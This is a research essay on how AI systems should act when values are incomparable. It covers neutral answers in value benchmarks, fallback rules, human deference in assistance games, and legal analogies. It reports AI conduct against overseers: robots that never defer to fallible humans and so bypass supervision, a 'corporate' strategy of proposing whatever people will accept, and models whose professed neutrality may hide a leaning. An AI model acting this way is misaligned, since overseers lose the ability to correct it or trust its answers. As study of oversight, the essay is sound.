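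These rates are far higher than in the kidney experiments, which found almost no indecision. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, and answering "Depends" points out that the question lacks detail. A kidney question supplies the detail and asks for a decision. A model that answers "Depends" to the question about values and picks a patient in the kidney question may be behaving sensibly. Its rate of neutral answers reveals little until we know which questions people would also decline to answer.

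### Views withheld and views absent

Developers have their own reasons for wanting neutral answers. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version of its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists the rules in that version, which include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, which it doesn't want models to pursue autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

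Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the constitution is meant to teach the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. An essay in Lawfare reports that it prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, so that Claude presents balanced perspectives and does not advocate.

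Reticence is a rule about what to say. A doctor who won't tell patients how to vote usually has a preference but keeps quiet because it isn't the doctor's place to share it. A model that follows such a rule may also have a stable leaning, or it may have none, and its answer would look the same either way. The difference matters to users because a hidden leaning could still affect which arguments the model mentions first or how strongly it puts them. It matters even more when the model acts as an agent, since a rule about voicing opinions doesn't determine what the model will choose.

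Mahajan and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They ranked each model's values twice, once from its abstract comparisons and once from its forced choices in the dilemmas, and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement was about 0.2 when the model also had to choose in the abstract comparisons. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally and the researchers dropped the neutral answers.

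Dropping the neutral answers made the rankings agree more, which suggests that the model was mostly neutral where its preferences were weak or missing. If those answers had concealed firm views, dropping them should have removed useful information and made the rankings agree less. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones also showed better agreement under this procedure.

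The dilemmas partly suggest the opposite. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, many were neutral so often that agreement between their choices and their stated priorities fell to zero or below. But when they had to choose in the same dilemmas, their choices matched those priorities fairly well. So they probably had a leaning they could act on in at least some of the cases where they stayed neutral. Mahajan and colleagues didn't design the experiment to answer this question, and rankings of 16 values are too coarse to show in which individual answers a model had a leaning it didn't express.

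GPT-4o's ranking of countries is just as ambiguous. Training may have taught the model to say that all lives count equally without removing an underlying bias, or the four-point scale may have produced a ranking that affects nothing else. Researchers would have to test whether the ranking predicts what the model does when nobody asks for its preferences, for example how it divides an aid budget. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour, so a ranking from forced choices may not predict what a model does elsewhere.

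## Who or what decides after no verdict, and at what cost?

When an evaluator returns no verdict, the agent that relies on it still does something. Suppose a city runs Policy B, which scores 4 on liberty and 6 on welfare, and someone proposes replacing it with Policy A, which scores 8 on liberty and 3 on welfare. The AI system that administers the city's programmes can't rank the two, because the permissible weights on liberty run from 0.3 to 0.6 and each policy wins at some of those weights. The city will still have one policy or the other tomorrow. The fallback is whatever determines which one, even if nobody designed it.

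### Five fallbacks and whom they favour

An option is undominated if no other option is better at every permissible weight. A and B are both undominated, so a system could pick either. It could also leave things as they are, choose at random, choose whichever option is easier to undo, or ask a person.

| Fallback | Result here | Whom it favours | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | B | People who do well under B | Make a settled question look contested |
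| Pick any undominated option | A or B | Whoever controls the order of the list or the system's habits | Get an option listed first |
| Randomise | A or B, 50% each | Supporters of options that would otherwise lose | Enter several versions of one option |
| Choose the most reversible | Whichever is easier to undo | People who gain from delay | Make a rival option look permanent |
| Ask a person | Whatever the person picks | The person asked, and whoever has their ear | Choose who gets asked, or overload them |

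Keeping the status quo after no verdict favours B, the existing option, because its supporters can win without showing that B is better. Suppose the permissible weights originally ran from 0.5 to 0.6, where A wins throughout. B's supporters only have to persuade the developer that 0.42 is permissible too. B leads by 5.16 to 5.10 at that weight, so there is no longer a verdict and B stays. If a coin flip decided instead, the same tactic would give B an even chance, and if a person decided, it would give B's supporters only a chance to make their case. A's supporters, in turn, have an incentive to present real disagreement as settled. A developer can make both tactics harder by requiring evidence before adding a weight to the range or removing one.

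Randomising has a different weakness, because adding a similar option changes the odds. Suppose A's supporters enter a second version that scores 7.9 on liberty and 3.1 on welfare. It is unranked against both A and B, so a system that draws evenly among the three will, two times in three, choose a policy that favours liberty. Drawing first between kinds of policy would prevent this, but then someone has to decide what counts as a kind. A system that picks freely among undominated options also has to keep track of those it has given up, or someone could lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off (a money pump).

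The best fallback depends partly on why the verdict is missing. If a study could supply the missing fact, a reversible option leaves time to run it. If A and B are incomparable, waiting won't produce a ranking, and the delay harms the people who would have done better under the other policy. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a donated kidney spoils before a committee decides.

### When is it worth asking a person?

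Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon study this question in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, using an "assistance game" that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. A robot tries to maximise a human's utility function, which only the human knows. The robot first estimates this function from some preferences the human sends. When it then has a new action to propose, it can carry out the action at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

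In one of their examples, a retailer's employee has to decide whether to refund a customer for a faulty product. Suppose the employee would pay immediately, and the robot proposes asking the customer to return the product first. The robot estimates a 60% chance that its proposal is better by 4 units and a 40% chance that it is worse by 4. The table shows the expected gain over the status quo.

| Robot's choice | Human always right | Human right 80% of the time | Human right 50% of the time |
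|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Deferring to someone who never errs is always optimal for an uncertain robot, because that person allows the good proposals and blocks the bad ones. If the human can err, deferring is not always optimal. In this example, the robot expects to be right 60% of the time, so it should defer if the human is right more often than that.

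A robot without uncertainty, by contrast, never defers to a fallible human. If it is sure that its proposal is better by 4, acting is worth 4. Deferring to an infallible human is also worth 4, but deferring to one who is right 80% of the time is worth only 3.2, because by the robot's calculation the human's mistakes can only block a good action. The same holds when the robot's certainty is mistaken, which is when supervision matters most. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not build such robots on models that give a single estimate of human utility without any measure of uncertainty.

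They illustrated this with 1,000 simulated games, each with a random utility function for the human and 30 noisy preferences generated from it. A robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred, as the theorem implies. Three other robots, which approximated their uncertainty in different ways, did defer. The more useful finding is that a rough measure of uncertainty led to much the same decisions as a careful one. However, the simulated robots were learning smooth mathematical functions, and larger reward models tend to be overconfident. An overconfident robot will defer too rarely even if it has some uncertainty.

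Asking also takes time. If each question lowers the human's utility by 1 unit, deferring to a human who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.6, and the robot should act instead. Any such loss stops a robot without uncertainty from deferring, even to someone infallible. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for sending messages. But if a person's time is scarce, a robot that ignored the time its questions take would not be maximising that person's utility.

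A company might prefer that its system ask too many questions rather than too few. The paper notes that companies that charge for use earn more when people interact with their systems more often. In what it calls the "corporate" strategy, the robot proposes whatever the human is most likely to accept. When the robot knows a consistent human's utility exactly, it can propose any improvement, however small, and the human will accept it, so reaching the best action can take many rounds.

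### Forced answers can make a person look unreliable

So far, the human in the game has had a complete ranking. Suppose instead that the human cares about liberty and welfare and finds A and B incomparable, but has to pick one whenever the robot asks. Benavoli and colleagues assume that such a person settles on a weight each time, and that the weight varies a little between occasions. The person will choose A when the weight is above 3/7 and B otherwise. If the weight averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the person will choose A about two times in three.

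A robot that assumes a single fixed ranking will treat this as a high error rate. The same person would almost never choose a policy that scored 2 on both values over A, because A is better at every weight. The apparent errors occur mostly where the values conflict. Forced answers therefore make a rational person look fallible, and a robot without uncertainty never defers to a fallible person. An uncertain robot may also defer less than it should, because it underestimates how reliable the person is.

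The proposed fix is to let people say that two options are incomparable. The robot then learns several utility functions instead of one, and ranks two actions only when all the functions agree. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a consistent person is then never dominated, so the robot never has a decisive reason to bypass them. They also expect such robots to ask more often, because several functions are harder to estimate than one.

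The repair also has a gap. In the game, the human keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better. If B is in place and the robot proposes A, deferring leads to B and acting at once leads to A. Neither result dominates the other, so the theorem doesn't show that the robot should ask. According to the paper, the robot takes no action in such cases, so the status quo remains whether or not the robot asks.

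The game also involves only one human, who has no reason to mislead a robot that is trying to help. Benavoli and colleagues accept that deception may arise when several people or systems take part. B's supporters could then report that A and B were incomparable when they preferred B, knowing that the city would keep what it had.

### Leaving hard choices to human commitment

In the assistance game, the robot asks because the human may know the answer. Chang proposes that a machine should also stop and wait for human input when it recognises that options are on a par, even though there is then no answer for the human to know.

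On this view, the human adds a commitment. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a February 2025 talk in which Chang distinguished committing from drifting. Someone who could happily spend their life with Tom, Dick or Harry may commit to Harry, and so make him the best partner for them. If they instead drift into a relationship with Harry, he remains on a par with the other two. A machine might predict which commitment a person would make, but Chang argues that acting on the prediction would lead to misalignment unless the person had actually made that commitment.

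Chang's team is trying to build this into software. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that flags a hard choice between two candidates. The hiring committee then says which values matter most. The committee's answer settles the case and changes the algorithm. The project was planned as one year of work with simplified "toy" models, so it can't yet show whether the method works in a real organisation.

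In the example of the two policies, if the city council commits to liberty and chooses A, the developer could raise the lowest permissible weight from 0.3 to just above 3/7. If the differences between policies follow the same bell curve as in the earlier table of permissible weights, the share of random pairs with a verdict rises from 82% to 89%, so one answer settles more than a third of the remaining hard choices. That saves time, but the change would be a mistake if the council had chosen A without meaning to commit to liberty, so the system has to ask whether the council meant to set a priority or only to decide this case. Job applicants could also complain that two people with the same qualifications got different results because one applied before the committee's commitment and the other after it.

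In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang gives a reason for asking a person that doesn't depend on commitments creating new value. She compares a machine that settles hard choices to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be good, but the child has lost the chance to make it. This argument is persuasive when the person asked has to live with the result. It is much weaker when a stranger reviews the case, because the stranger takes the decision away from the person affected, just as a machine would.

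*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) draws a stricter conclusion from Chang's theory. Machine learning needs an objective that gives each option a single score, and single scores can't represent parity. Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices, and that people should not ask it to, because resolving them means deciding what matters to us.

Goodman's main example is how to define fairness in a hiring algorithm. One definition requires calibration, so that 80% of the men and 80% of the women who score 0.8 turn out to be good employees. Another requires that the men and women who would be good employees receive the same average score. Suppose every applicant scores 0.8 or 0.2, the scores are calibrated, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women would be good employees. Those men then average 0.68, and those women average 0.47. Raising the women's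 scores would close the gap but break the calibration. Goodman cites a proof that such conditions generally can't all hold together.

The proof shows that the designer must give something up. It doesn't show that the definitions are on a par, since one of them could still be better for hiring. Goodman's conclusion restricts who chooses the definition. Once people have committed to one, an AI system can apply it to every candidate, so it could still make most of the individual decisions.

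It is less clear whether people can commit on a machine's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) agree that robots can't create reasons by committing, but they doubt that designers or users can do so for a robot that acts autonomously. A designer who commits to liberty in the abstract may never have imagined the case in which the robot applies that commitment.

### Choosing without resolving

Wang agrees that hard choices exist and that current systems mishandle them, but criticises how Chang and Goodman apply the idea to AI. Neither says clearly enough which systems they mean. Goodman wrote before ChatGPT and discusses only two kinds of machine learning. Neither author considers that a language model can call a choice hard and explain why. Chang also defines hard choices by the reasons an agent has, but no existing AI system responds to reasons in the sense she intends. Wang's complaint that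 they offer nothing constructive has weakened since Chang's team began building its model.

Wang's own concern is the "resolution problem". A coin toss or a weighted sum is enough to select an option, but to resolve a hard choice, an agent must form a preference it lacked, through deliberation and without learning new facts. Sartre's student could do this by reconsidering what kind of person he wanted to be. No known technology lets an AI system revise its objectives in a comparable way. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but they follow learning rules that people designed for human purposes.

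Developers probably should not want to solve this problem. A system that can change its priorities to settle a hard choice might also change them in other ways, and people would find its objectives harder to track. Wang adds that we may want to make some trade-offs between values ourselves, however capable machines become.

Wang suggests, however, that resolution could matter for accountability. A random draw breaks the connection between an agent's internal states and its actions, so it is hard to hold the agent responsible for the result. If we wanted to hold AI agents responsible for hard choices, they would have to resolve them themselves. Wang calls this a big "if", and it seems too uncertain to justify the risk at present. We can already hold a developer responsible for deciding to use a random draw, and an operator for deciding where to use it.

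Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome the gaps in responsibility that autonomous machines create, because a machine could take over the burden of choosing when every option involves a grave loss. But an institution could describe an ordinary decision as tragic to avoid answering for it. A fallback that spares people from blame gives them another reason to make a settled question look contested.

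### When there is no time to ask

Wang points out that a self-driving system that handed over every hard choice would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over. Handing over every hard choice would probably cause the same problems in algorithmic trading and in some uses in medicine and war.

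Even when there is time to ask a human, there can be too many questions for people to answer. Suppose a content moderation system makes a million decisions a day and has no verdict on 18% of them, the share of random pairs left unranked by weights from 0.3 to 0.6. At one minute per question, the 180,000 questions would occupy 375 people working eight-hour shifts. Tired reviewers also make more mistakes, and in the refund example, deferring stops being worthwhile once the human is right less than 60% of the time. Someone who floods reviewers with disputed cases can therefore make human oversight worse than none.

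In these settings, people have to decide in advance, as they already do with self-driving systems. As Wang describes, the planner repeatedly compares possible paths by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. The planner can always choose a path, but only because somebody settled the trade-off earlier, perhaps without thinking of it as a moral decision.

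A developer could also rank some values strictly first, so the system never weighs them against others. Benavoli and colleagues recommend this for shutdown commands. If obeying a command is worth 100 points and each task is worth up to 10, eleven tasks could outweigh the command, so they rank obedience above any number of tasks. The method suits a clear instruction whose consequences people have prepared for. It works badly for "do not kill", because every car journey might kill someone, so a strict ban would rule out driving.

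People who write a rule in advance can't see the cases it will govern. They can partly make up for this by reviewing a sample of past hard choices and adjusting the rule, though the review comes too late to help anyone the first version harmed. Reviewing a sample takes far fewer people than answering every question as it comes up.

### Courts that may not decline to rule

Judges also meet questions that their rules don't settle, and many legal systems forbid them to leave such cases undecided. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code of 1804, a judge who refuses to rule because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Article 4 ended a practice from the Revolution, when French judges could refer doubtful points of law to the legislature while the parties waited.

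A judge who must decide a case can still admit that the law was incomplete. Article 5 of the same code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case, so a ruling settles the parties' dispute but leaves the general question open. Courts also have public rules for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. A claimant who has the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, without the court having to find the claim false. This fallback preserves the status quo, but the parties know about it beforehand, and lawmakers can defend or change it.

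International law offers a famous exception. The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the Court held that either would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether they would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the Court adopted it on the President's casting vote.

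Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented, objecting that the Court should not have declined to answer because the law was uncertain. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin defended the outcome, arguing that in an advisory opinion, unlike in a dispute between two states, the Court can report a gap in the law and leave others to fill it. No party was waiting for a judgment in 1996, but the lack of an answer still benefited states with nuclear weapons, which could go on claiming that their most extreme plans might be lawful.

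The comparison supports labelling a tie-break as a tie-break, as a court does when it applies the burden of proof. It also suggests that returning no verdict is easier to accept in advice than in a decision someone is waiting for. A chatbot can give no verdict on whether a user should emigrate, because the user can keep thinking about it. A system that chooses which of two patients gets a kidney is closer to the French judge, because refusing to choose would still determine what happens to both patients.

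The comparison gives weaker support to the claim that AI systems should always reach a verdict. Judges are barred from refusing to rule because people can't lawfully settle many disputes without a court, whereas an AI system can often hand a case to someone with more authority. Judges also get their authority from a constitution, give reasons, and work under appeal courts and legislatures that can correct them, and they see few enough cases to hear each party. A developer who cites the judge's duty to decide as a reason for scoring everything would need some equivalent of those safeguards, including a way for the people affected to contest the fallback.
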